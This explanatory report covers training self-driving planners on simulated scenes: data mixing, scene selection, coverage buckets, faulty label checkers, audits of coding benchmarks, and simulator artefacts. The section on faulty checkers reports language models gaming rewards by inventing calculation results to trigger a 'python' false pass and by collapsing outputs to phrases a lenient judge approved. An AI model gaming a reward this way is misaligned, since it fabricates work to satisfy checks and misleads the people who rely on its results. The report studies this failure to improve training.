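The formula for the average error also shows why a planner can lose its ability to drive normally. If a developer continues training on only dangerous scenes, q is 100%, and mistakes in ordinary driving no longer count toward the average error. Mixing in ordinary scenes, as the Stuttgart and Delft researchers did, reduces this risk but does not remove it.

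### SimScale: adding more and more simulated scenes

In the Stuttgart study, fifty scenes were enough to change a planner's behaviour. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) added up to 237,000 simulated scenes to a fixed set of about 100,000 real ones from NAVSIM's training set.

The experiment created scenes by moving the test car up to 20 m forwards or backwards and up to 2 m sideways from its recorded path, with the surrounding traffic reacting to it. A rule-based planner that knew every vehicle's true position then supplied the label. The experiment also tested labels that used human paths to steer the car back to the recorded route. Some scenes include near collisions or cut-ins, but others include cars that have only drifted off-centre, so the experiment varies the amount of simulated data without specifically varying the amount of danger.

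The table gives scores on the second version of NAVSIM, out of 100.

| Planner | Output | Hard test, real data only | Hard test, with simulation | Ordinary test, real data only | Ordinary test, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | One path | 24.4 | 30.2 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | Several paths | 27.5 | 32.6 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense | Scores for a fixed list of paths | 38.3 | 46.9 | 82.3 | 84.6 |

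Ordinary driving improved too, so adding more than twice as many simulated scenes as real ones did not cause forgetting on this measure. But on the hard test, which combines 244 recorded scenes with 4,164 rendered ones, DiffusionDrive's score on one comfort measure fell from 72.8 to 31.9 on the rendered scenes. Tian and colleagues attribute this partly to the rule-based planner that supplied the labels. Despite this drop, DiffusionDrive gained 6.3 points on the rendered scenes, but only 0.8 on the recorded ones. The rendered scenes resemble the simulated training data more closely, so the gain across the whole test may overstate the benefit on real images.

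The best amount of simulated data depended on the planner. LTF began to get worse once there was one simulated scene for every real one, while DiffusionDrive was still improving at the largest amount tested. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels, since several simulated versions of one real scene can have quite different right answers, and a planner with a single output tends to blend them.

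Their fitted curves use the logarithm of the total amount of data. A straight line on that scale means that each doubling adds about the same number of points, so the benefit per scene keeps shrinking. Gains from the labels that led back to the recorded route levelled off sooner, probably because those labels added little variety. Reactive traffic also helped. GTRS-Dense scored 44.4 with 120,000 scenes in which other vehicles responded to the test car, compared with 43.7 with 141,000 scenes in which they did not.

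### The synthetic share

A developer can set the share of synthetic examples in each training batch separately from their number in the dataset. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025), a study of object detection, used ten synthetic images for every real one but drew half of each batch from each kind. Each real image therefore came up ten times as often as each synthetic one. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025), a robotics study, also uses the share to balance the two kinds of data. Training on a small real set alone leads to overfitting, but a large simulated set would dominate the training error if its share simply matched its size.

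The best mix of real and simulated data varies between studies. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) trained robots on 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations and found that performance peaked when each set made up about half of the training mix. In a related comparison on one task, robots that started with the mixture succeeded 70.0% of the time after a further stage of training, compared with 60.0% for those that started with simulation only and 46.7% for real data only. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) proposes a rule for narrowing the range to test. When the larger dataset, of size M, is more than five times the size of the smaller one, N, the smaller set's share should lie between N/(N + M) and √(N/M). The rule fitted that study's own experiments, but for 50 and 1,000 demonstrations it gives a range of 5% to 22%, well below the half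 that worked best in *Where Success Breaks*. Developers will probably have to test several shares for each system.

Even a little real data helps a lot. *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (2025) found the largest gains when the share of real data in the training set rose from zero to 10%. Training on synthetic data first and real data afterwards also beat simply mixing the two in 69 of 89 comparisons. With rare dangers, however, the final stage might make the model forget those that appear only in the synthetic data.

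*Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) trained a model to spot bubbles, a rare failure in automated laboratories, and varied the share of synthetic images while keeping the total at 2,240. Accuracy hardly changed with up to 25% synthetic images and was still at least 99.17% with 75%, but dropped markedly with 100%. The task was easy, with accuracy close to the maximum, so the result is weak evidence of how much synthetic data can be used to train a planner before its performance drops.

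### Choosing scenes instead of adding them all

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, selected scenes from the SimScale collection instead of using all of them. They call their method AutoScale. It represents each scene as a list of numbers describing the traffic, the road layout and the test car's movement, and sorts the scenes into 64 groups. It then tests the planner on 20,000 simulated scenes kept out of training. For each test scene where the planner does badly, it ranks the candidates for training by

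(1 + predicted gain for the group) × (1 − score on the test scene) × similarity to the test scene

The predicted gain comes from earlier rounds of training and lies between 0 and 1. If the planner scores 0.2 on a test scene and the predicted gain is 0.5, a candidate with similarity 0.9 gets a priority of 1.08. If the planner scores 0.9, the same candidate gets a priority of only 0.18, even with a predicted gain of 1.

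With 50,000 selected scenes, DiffusionDrive scored 32.4 on the hard test, almost the same as with all 237,000 scenes labelled by the rule-based planner (32.6). With 50,000 scenes drawn evenly from the collection, it scored 29.5. LTF scored 31.5 with the selected scenes and 30.2 with the 237,000, but this is a weaker comparison because *SimScale* had already found that LTF gets worse with too many simulated scenes. The selected scenes gave no advantage on the ordinary test. AutoScale also takes a lot of computation, since it retrained the planner in each of five rounds of selection.

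### Coverage buckets

Developers can also choose scenes by listing their properties and counting the combinations, as chip engineers do. Ten properties with five values each (five kinds of weather, five speed ranges and so on) give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At the Stuttgart group's rendering time of 1.4 hours per clip, one graphics processor would need about 1,560 years to render one clip of each combination.

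Counting only pairs of properties makes the task manageable. Ten properties form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which gives 1,125 buckets. Every scene fills 45 buckets, one for each pair. If each value is equally likely, 200 random scenes will leave an average of 0.3 buckets empty.

Scenes that cover every pair of properties can still miss a danger that needs three at once, such as heavy rain, a cut-in and worn lane markings. A random scene has a 1 in 125 chance of containing all three, so there is a 20% chance that none of the 200 scenes will. There are 15,000 buckets for triples, so developers might use them only for properties they expect to interact. One scene per bucket may be enough to reveal a failure but not to train a model. Developers would need 2,500 scenes to average 100 in every pairwise bucket.

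### Setting the next batch

Suppose a developer can create 1,000 new scenes. One approach is to estimate the harm from each bucket by multiplying how often the situation occurs, how often the system fails in it, and how bad a failure would be. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Occurrences per 10,000 km | Failure rate | Severity | Expected harm | Scenes by harm | Scenes by failure rate alone |
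|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car narrows the lane | 50 | 2% | 1 | 1.00 | 141 | 14 |
| Cut-in during rain | 2 | 10% | 10 | 2.00 | 282 | 70 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 0.1 | 40% | 100 | 4.00 | 564 | 282 |
| Overturned lorry blocks the road | 0.001 | 90% | 100 | 0.09 | 13 | 634 |

Choosing scenes by failure rate alone would fill most of the batch with overturned lorries, which the system almost never meets. Expected harm seems a better starting point, but it doesn't measure how much the system would learn from another scene. In the TaxiNet study, for example, extra images of the network's failures did not help. AutoScale uses past rounds to try to predict the gain from adding more scenes.

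The estimates may be poor. If a system passes all ten tests in a bucket, its failure rate there could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), so it makes sense to keep testing every bucket, including those that look safe. Choosing a batch by harm also changes the proportions of different dangers, so the simple base-rate correction no longer applies to a model trained on that batch.

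A full coverage map does not show gaps in properties that nobody listed. For example, every bucket for weather, speed and distance can be full even if every generated pedestrian is an adult. Sometimes an unlisted property shows up indirectly, as the aircraft's shadow did when the TaxiNet researchers varied the time of day. AutoScale forms its groups automatically but has the same limitation, because its scene descriptions leave out weather and light.

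### Mobileye's account of its own practice

Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), a blog post from May, describes a process that could help find such properties. Mobileye makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and says it receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. Its Meteor software searches recordings for failures that recur, proposes a cause, and retrieves similar scenes to test it. If the explanation holds up, Meteor selects recorded examples for training. Another tool, Genario, then generates variations with different objects, positions, road layouts, lighting and weather.

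In Mobileye's example, the system misses hazards on the road. Meteor's hypothesis is that the model gives too little weight to small, low or ambiguous obstacles, particularly when they are far away or blend into the road surface. A developer could then add "contrast with the road" to the coverage map. The error tables used for the car detector had the weakness of containing only failures. Testing Meteor's hypothesis on further scenes could avoid this, but only if the retrieved scenes include cases that the system handled correctly. Mobileye does not say whether they do, or how Meteor recognises a missed hazard.

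Mobileye deliberately leaves "black swan" events, combinations of rare conditions that are unlikely ever to recur, out of its training. This is a reasonable way to allocate training resources, but the system still has to cope with such events on the road. The post describes what the company says it does but gives no failure rates from before and after training, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

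## When the checker is wrong

More scenes in a bucket help only if the checker labels them correctly. If the checker is wrong about wet roads, training on a thousand extra wet-road scenes will reinforce its mistake in the model.

### Three kinds of fault

A checker may contain a coding mistake, a wrong model of the world or a specification error, and the braking rule can go wrong in all three ways.

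A checker with a coding mistake doesn't compute what its programmer intended. Suppose the programmer leaves the 2 out of v²/(2μg). At 20 m/s on a dry road, the checker will then require 71.0 m instead of 45.5 m and label many safe cases "brake". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers for language models, describes a real checker for maths that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

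When the checker's model of the world is wrong, the program applies the intended formula to a false assumption. Suppose rain halves the friction coefficient, from μ = 0.8 to 0.4. The car now needs 20 m to react and 51.0 m to brake, or 71.0 m in total. (This matches the figure for the coding mistake because leaving out the 2 has the same effect as halving μ.) A checker that still assumes 0.8 will wrongly label every gap between 45.5 and 71.0 m as safe. A car that follows those labels and reacts only at 45.5 m will have 25.5 m left for braking, half of what it needs. It will lose half its kinetic energy before hitting the obstacle at 14.1 m/s, or about 51 km/h.

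In a specification error, the written requirement is wrong, though the program and its facts may be right. *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) defines such an error as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". In one of its examples, a stationary delivery robot kept a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had considered that a robot could be unsafe while doing nothing. In another, a military targeting device reset its coordinates to its own position after a battery change, as its programmers had intended, and soldiers called in a fatal air strike on themselves.

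Hollander's slides contrast specification errors only with faults in the machine. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a finer division. It describes a proposal for proving AI systems safe using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces the proof. The speaker objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world.

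Each fault needs a different kind of investigation. A colleague who reads the code can spot the missing 2, but will find nothing wrong with μ = 0.8 if the documentation also gives 0.8. To catch that error, somebody has to measure braking on a wet road. Neither step would have helped the woman in the wheelchair. Even a mathematical proof checker has this limit. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

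### Random errors and consistent errors

Suppose the training set contains 100 scenes with a wet road, a speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 60 m. The right label is "brake". If the checker gets 10% of labels wrong at random, about 90 scenes will be labeled "brake" and 10 "safe". A model that outputs probabilities will learn to give "brake" a probability of about 90%.

More generally, if the true probability of "brake" is p and a share e of the labels flips at random, the model will learn

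e + (1 − 2e)p

If e is below 50%, this is above 50% exactly when p is. A model that picks the likelier answer will therefore still pick the right one, but it will need more examples to do so reliably.

Because of the friction error, the checker labels all 100 scenes "safe". There are no correct labels to offset the wrong ones, and adding scenes only makes the model more confident. The checker also gives wet roads the same labels as dry roads, so the model learns that a wet surface makes no difference.

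Random errors average out only partly, which matters if a developer wants the car to act on a low probability of danger. If the car brakes at 2% and 10% of the labels flip at random, the model will predict a 10% chance of danger in a harmless scene, and the car will brake in every scene. A developer who knows the error rate e can correct this by subtracting e from the predicted probability and dividing by 1 − 2e. No such formula can correct the friction error, because the labels contain no information about where the true boundary lies on a wet road.

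### Why searching for failures collects checker mistakes

Many of the methods described so far run a model on generated scenes, keep the cases that fail the check and train on them. This selects for mistakes by both the model and the checker.

Let m be the model's error rate and c the checker's error rate. Assume that the question has a yes-or-no answer, that the checker compares the model's answer with its own, and that their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The checker alone is wrong in a share c(1 − m) of cases and the model alone in a share m(1 − c), so the checker is at fault in

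c(1 − m) / [c(1 − m) + m(1 − c)]

of the disagreements. This is simple arithmetic, not an experimental finding. The table applies it to 100,000 cases with a checker that is wrong 1% of the time.

| Model's error rate | Only the checker is wrong | Only the model is wrong | Disagreements where the checker is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99 | 91% |

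The checker is equally accurate in all three rows, but it causes a growing share of the disagreements because the model makes fewer mistakes. In the last row, a developer who adds every disagreement to the training set with the checker's label will add ten wrong labels for every right one. By contrast, filtering candidate answers is least reliable when the model is poor.

Many real disagreements are checker errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit which found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a maths checker were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a dataset of a language model's supposedly wrong answers to maths problems. In a first sample of 20, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and some answers were equivalent to the key but in a different format.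 After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the dataset. The formula doesn't predict these percentages exactly, because a maths problem has many possible answers, so the model and the key can give different wrong ones.

The independence assumption is doubtful. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker, which had no reference answers to compare with, rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Models presumably also make more mistakes on hard problems. To allow for this, let b be the share of cases in which both are wrong. The checker's share of the blame becomes

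(c − b) / (c + m − 2b)

Suppose the checker is wrong in 1% of cases (c), the model in 0.1% (m), and both in 0.05% (b), so that half of the model's errors coincide with checker errors. The checker is then at fault in 95% of disagreements, slightly more than the 91% under independence. If c and m are swapped, making the checker the more accurate of the two, the same overlap lowers its share from 9% to 5%. The formula for independent errors therefore seems good enough as a warning, but not for estimating how many labels are wrong.

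The checker's error rate may also change as the model improves. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

Training on the checker's labels also makes the model's errors depend on the checker's. Before training, a model might correctly answer "brake" at 60 m on a wet road where the checker's label is wrongly "safe", and the search would record a disagreement. After enough training on the checker's labels, the model also answers "safe" and the disagreement disappears. A falling number of counterexamples can therefore mean either that the model has improved or that it has learned the checker's mistakes.

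### Faulty tests in two coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks show how many faults can survive in professionally written tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the existing code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix solves the problem and leaves the rest of the code working.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 problems, each checked by at least six software engineers. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, and OpenAI says that at least this share had tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example,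 one test imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

Most of these are closer to specification errors than to coding mistakes. The tests run as intended, but they check for a particular change to a project instead of accepting any correct solution to the written problem.

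The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, though The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, but o3 consistently solved them, so tests that reject correct solutions are probably rarer among them. Selecting the failures of a good model produced a sample with many faulty tests, as the disagreement formula would suggest.

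OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. In the audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

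OpenAI conducted both audits and competes on these benchmarks. The Decoder suggests it may have a strategic motive, since a benchmark with leaked answers can make rival models look better. The second audit has some outside support. In the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who had independently checked the full set estimated that 15% to 24% of it was unsolvable.

These benchmarks exist to evaluate models, so the audits don't measure how faulty tests affect training, but they do show that a pass can be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the project's release notes. A reward based on such tests would favour remembering the original fix over writing a correct one.

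### Training with faulty checkers

Several experiments have trained language models with deliberately faulty checkers. They all use reinforcement learning. The model answers each problem several times, the checker scores each answer, and training makes the answers that beat the average for that problem more likely. If the checker's errors are random, the average training signal shrinks by the factor

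J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-alarm rate

If the checker's false positive and false negative rates are both 20%, J (one minus the sum of the two rates) is 0.6, so learning should be slower but still go in the right direction. At J = 0 there is no learning signal, and below 0 the model learns the opposite of what the developer wants.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) also tested consistent errors. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where an exact checker is available for comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new sums after training. The untrained models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

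| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers, at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
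| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors only delay learning. This fits Qwen better than OLMo, which ended 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Consistent false alarms did little harm because the models could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

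Consistent false passes did much more damage, and how much depended on what the models had to do to get one. The models could easily put "Certainly" in front of an honest calculation. To include "python", they wrote code-like text followed by an invented result, so training rewarded them for inventing results instead of calculating. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and the results were close to those with a correct checker.

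The friction error is most like the version in which the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right one. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, yet the results were worse than with errors on both sides, especially for OLMo, possibly because one-sided errors consistently push the model towards answers that are too high or too low. With the friction error, every wrong label pushes the car towards braking too late.

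Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied random errors in tests of short Python programs. In one condition, they sometimes reversed the test results for all of a model's attempts at a problem. When the chance of a reversal was 20%, the average score of Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 it reached with correct tests, though the 95% interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. At 30%, the loss was 2.0 points, and at 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

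Errors that affected individual attempts or tests did more harm than errors that affected all attempts alike. At an error rate of 10%, the best score during training was 85.4 to 86.4 with the first kind, 89.1 to 89.3 with the second, and 90.0 with no errors. These figures come from only a few training runs each. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, and say that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. The results therefore offer little reassurance about a checker that is always wrong in a particular situation, such as on wet roads.

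Zhu and Kang studied answer keys instead of checkers. They replaced correct answers to maths problems with a model's own wrong answers and kept these fixed throughout training. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy across five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The loss at 100% is surprisingly small, partly because the model could still learn the required answer format. Rewarding format alone worked about as well as training on entirely wrong answers.

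Training the model on random integers as answers reduced its accuracy to below where it started. This is consistent with random errors averaging out, because almost none of these labels were right, which left no correct signal to recover.

In the same study, Zhu and Kang examined 600 database queries from a public training set and found errors in 372 of them (62%). Models trained on the original set were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected version. This is probably the most realistic of the experiments because the wrong labels were ordinary human mistakes.

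Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm from a faulty checker depends less on its error rate than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. In one study, tests that accepted some wrong programs raised the training score by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. In another, the checker was a language model that tended to approve generic opening phrases, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

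Some of this applies to driving only with changes. Suppose the simulator gives wet roads the friction of dry ones. A planner that learns from fixed labels will copy this error, but it can't search for a false pass, because the generator has already chosen every scene and its label. A planner that learns from rewards can also exploit the error. If the reward includes progress, driving fast in the rain will earn more than slowing down.

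### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to audit a sample of labels by hand. After correcting their checking procedure, Zhu and Kang inspected 100 new cases and found no errors. This only shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would have needed about 3,000 cases without an error.

A random sample can also miss a fault in a rare bucket. If one scene in a thousand has a wet road and a gap between 45.5 and 71.0 m, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one. Auditing a few cases from every bucket would be more likely to catch the fault. But the auditor needs better information than the checker has, such as braking distances measured in the rain, or the audit will just confirm the checker's μ = 0.8.

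Auditing can also show which repairs would help most. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false passes. In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker in one training step out of ten, which mostly repaired the damage from "Certainly" and from accepting approximate answers. For "python", they needed it in every second step.

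A second checker can catch errors that the first one misses. If two checkers each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about a yes-or-no question in only 0.01% of cases. But independence is hard to achieve. One study in the survey found that nine leading language models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Two teams that program the braking rule separately will probably not both forget the 2, but if they take μ from the same table, their checkers will both give 45.5 m. A second checker based on recorded stopping distances would be more useful.

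A second checker can re-examine only the answers that the first one rejects. TinyV, a small language model, does this for a maths checker. Gupta and Joshi report that it improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. But TinyV can't correct false passes, which are the more dangerous errors in reinforcement learning, because it doesn't examine accepted answers.

Human review of disagreements between the checker and the model uses people's time more efficiently than random audits. In the example with c = 1% and m = 0.1%, people would review 1,098 disagreements out of 100,000 cases and find 999 errors by the checker and 99 by the model. They would miss the cases in which both are wrong. Reviewers also make mistakes and disagree with one another. Three experts examined each of 1,699 problems to create SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI still found about 82 faulty ones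 among the 500 that remained.

Abstention works well when the developer knows which of the checker's assumptions are uncertain. Suppose μ could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. At 20 m/s, the checker can label gaps under 45.5 m "brake" and gaps over 71.0 m "safe", and abstain in between. This removes the wrong labels but leaves the model with no examples in the range where the decision is hardest. The developer could instead label everything under 71.0 m "brake", which is safer on wet roads but teaches the car to brake too early on dry ones. Both options require the developer to have questioned the value of 0.8.

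The last remedy changes the training calculation and leaves the labels alone. Natarajan and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to correct for random errors in yes-or-no labels when their rates are known. Let α be the chance that a true "brake" gets the label "safe", and β the chance of the reverse. Let L(brake) be the usual training penalty if the right answer is "brake", and L(safe) the penalty if it is "safe". For an example labelled "brake", the corrected penalty is

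[(1 − β) L(brake) − α L(safe)] / (1 − α − β)

For an example labelled "safe", the two answers swap, and so do the two rates. With α = β = 10%, the penalty for a "brake" label is 1.125 L(brake) − 0.125 L(safe). If the right answer is "brake", 90% of the labels will be "brake" and 10% will be "safe", and the average corrected penalty is exactly L(brake). The effects of the wrong labels cancel out on average, but the penalty varies more from one example to the next. This variation grows as α + β approaches 100%.

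The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the right answer, not on anything else about the scene. The friction error breaks this assumption. On wet roads with gaps between 45.5 and 71.0 m, α is 100% and β is zero, so the formula divides by zero. Using the average error rate over all roads avoids dividing by zero, but it adjusts dry-road labels that were already right and doesn't recover the missing labels.

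Results with language models show the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) applied corrections of this kind to rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that one of these corrections raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker wrongly rejected certain formats. With naturally occurring checker errors, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang tried the same correction on answer keys that contained a model's own mistakes, and it failed even when it used the true error rates.

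None of these methods helps much with a specification error if the auditors, the second checker and the reviewers all work from the same written requirement. Hollander recommends random tests that combine many unusual conditions, citing a Cruise self-driving car that hit a fire engine running a red light on the wrong side of the road. He also recommends looking for general patterns behind each error, so the stationary robot might lead engineers to ask when a stationary car is dangerous. This could reveal errors that nobody would have listed in advance. But a checker built from the faulty requirement will pass the bad behaviour, so a person still has to look at the run and notice the problem.

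## Simulator artefacts and the need for independent tests

Someone watching simulated runs can notice only the bad behaviour that occurs in the simulator. A system can do well there and badly on the road because it has learned to recognise generated images instead of the danger in them, or because the test contains the same mistake as the training data.

### Learning to recognise generated images

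An artefact is a feature of generated images that real ones lack, such as blurred edges or the too evenly blue sky that Hollander warned about in 2016. Artefacts do the most harm when they correlate with the label. Suppose a developer has 10,000 recorded scenes, 10 of them dangerous, and adds 2,000 generated scenes, all dangerous. A model that labels every generated scene dangerous and every recorded scene safe will be right on 11,990 of the 12,000 scenes, or 99.9%. It will score about the same on a test set with the same mix. On the road, where every scene is real, it will never report a danger.

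A developer can check whether a model has learned a simulator artefact by running it on generated scenes that contain no danger. A model that has learned the artefact will raise false alarms in many of these scenes but in hardly any recorded ones. Testing the model on real dangers would be more direct, but developers use the generator because they have few real examples.

The Stuttgart and Delft studies both trained their planners on a mix of generated dangerous scenes and recordings of ordinary driving, so the planners could in principle have learned to take evasive action whenever an image looked rendered. NeuroNCAP uses a separate renderer, so a quirk of one program cannot explain the planners' results on it, but flaws that many renderers share, such as smeared detail in the distance, still could. Every NeuroNCAP scene also contains a threat, so the test never penalises a planner for taking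 evasive action when there is no danger.

Planners reacting to the look of rendered images probably explains a small part of the results at most. In the Stuttgart experiments, training on attacks aimed at DiffusionDrive improved it far more than training on scripted cars did. Both sets used the same renderer and the same kind of label, so a reaction to the look of the images could not produce that difference, though it could account for some of the gain from both sets. The groups' tests of ordinary driving would not reveal such a reaction, because they used recorded images, on which a planner that swerves only in rendered scenes would behave normally. Testing the planners in rendered scenes without a threat would show whether they swerve at the rendering itself.

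### Separating the artefact from the danger

The obvious countermeasure is to generate ordinary scenes too. If the developer in the example adds 2,000 harmless generated scenes, a model that calls every generated image dangerous will be wrong in 2,010 of 14,000 cases. The model then has to use the content of the generated images to classify them.

But training still barely penalises the model for missing danger in the recorded images. A model that calls every recorded image safe, and looks for danger only in generated images, makes 10 errors on the 14,000 images. A network may find it easier to learn one way of recognising danger and apply it to all images, but doing so barely reduces the training error. The artefact would be completely uninformative only if the share of dangerous scenes were the same in both sets. At one in a thousand, 2,000 dangerous generated scenes would require nearly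 two million harmless ones.

Training only on generated images also removes the link, because all of them have the artefact. But the model may still rely on details that real images lack, and it learns nothing from the recordings.

Developers can also vary the rendering so that no particular sky, texture or lighting goes with danger. They can pause a simulation and save the same moment in several kinds of weather. This prevents the model from relying on features that vary, but it can still rely on those that stay the same in every version. If no setting adds dirt to the lens, for example, the model can still recognise simulated images by their lack of dirt.

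Edited recordings keep most of the real scene, and a developer can pair each dangerous scene with a harmless one that has the same background. A model then can't use the background to tell them apart. But the inserted vehicle may have a faint outline or the wrong shadow, and the model could learn to treat vehicles with these flaws as threats. Inserting harmless vehicles by the same method would make this clue much less useful. Methods based on Gaussian splatting usually re-render the whole view, so the ordinary scenes need to be re-rendered in the same way. Editing also doesn't correct a wrong model of how the vehicles move.

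### Detectors trained on a computer game

A model may do worse on real images than on simulated ones even if it has not confused the artefact with the danger. Researchers call this the simulation-to-reality gap. *Driving in the Matrix* (Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues, 2016), the University of Michigan study that had encouraged Hollander, trained a car detector on images from *Grand Theft Auto V* and tested it on real ones.

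The game supplied a rough box around each vehicle, and the group used software to tighten the boxes. The game's graphics memory records which pixels belong to a car, but two overlapping cars form a single patch, so the software separated them using each pixel's distance. It also added boxes for distant cars that the game drew but did not include in its physics calculations.

The group trained the same network on three sets of game images and, for comparison, on 2,975 real images from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They tested each network on 7,481 images from KITTI, another real dataset, which was not used in training. The table gives average precision in per cent, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70%. "Hard" includes small cars and cars that are largely hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

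| Training images | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,975 real | 62.5 | 42.7 | 35.7 |
| 10,000 from the game | 55.4 | 38.3 | 29.0 |
| 50,000 from the game | 68.6 | 50.1 | 39.3 |
| 200,000 from the game | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |

The detector did worse when trained on 10,000 game images than on fewer than a third as many real ones, but with 50,000 game images it did better. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues conclude that a detector learns less from a simulated image than from a real one, because lighting, colour and texture vary more in reality, but that using more simulated images can make up for this. Returns diminished quickly. Going from 50,000 to 200,000 images added about 2.5 points on cars of moderate detection difficulty, 2.8 on hard ones and nothing on easy ones.

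The paper claims that simulation can outperform real training data. Its result is impressive for 2016, but shows less than that claim might suggest. The real training set was small, and its boxes came from coarse outlines, which may have hurt the detector trained on it, because the test requires tight boxes. On the other hand, both real datasets come from Germany and show similar cars and roads, which should have helped that detector. The paper has no comparison with a detector trained on 50,000 real images or on part of KITTI. All the networks also started from weights learned on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, so even the detectors trained on the game had already learned from some real images. The test also covered only finding ordinary cars, not responding to danger.

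### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent driving studies rarely measure the gap directly, which would require running the same system through the same situations in a simulator and in a real car and comparing the results.

*SimScale* comes closest among the studies of planners, since DiffusionDrive gained only about an eighth as much on recorded test scenes as on rendered ones. Comparing gains seems more useful than comparing overall performance for deciding whether to add generated data. However, the test had so few recorded scenes that the smaller gain is imprecise, and the recorded and rendered scenes may also differ in difficulty.

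The road test in *World Engine* was too short to measure the gap. Even after 200 km without an intervention, the true rate could be as high as one per 67 km (the upper limit at 95% confidence, if interventions are independent).

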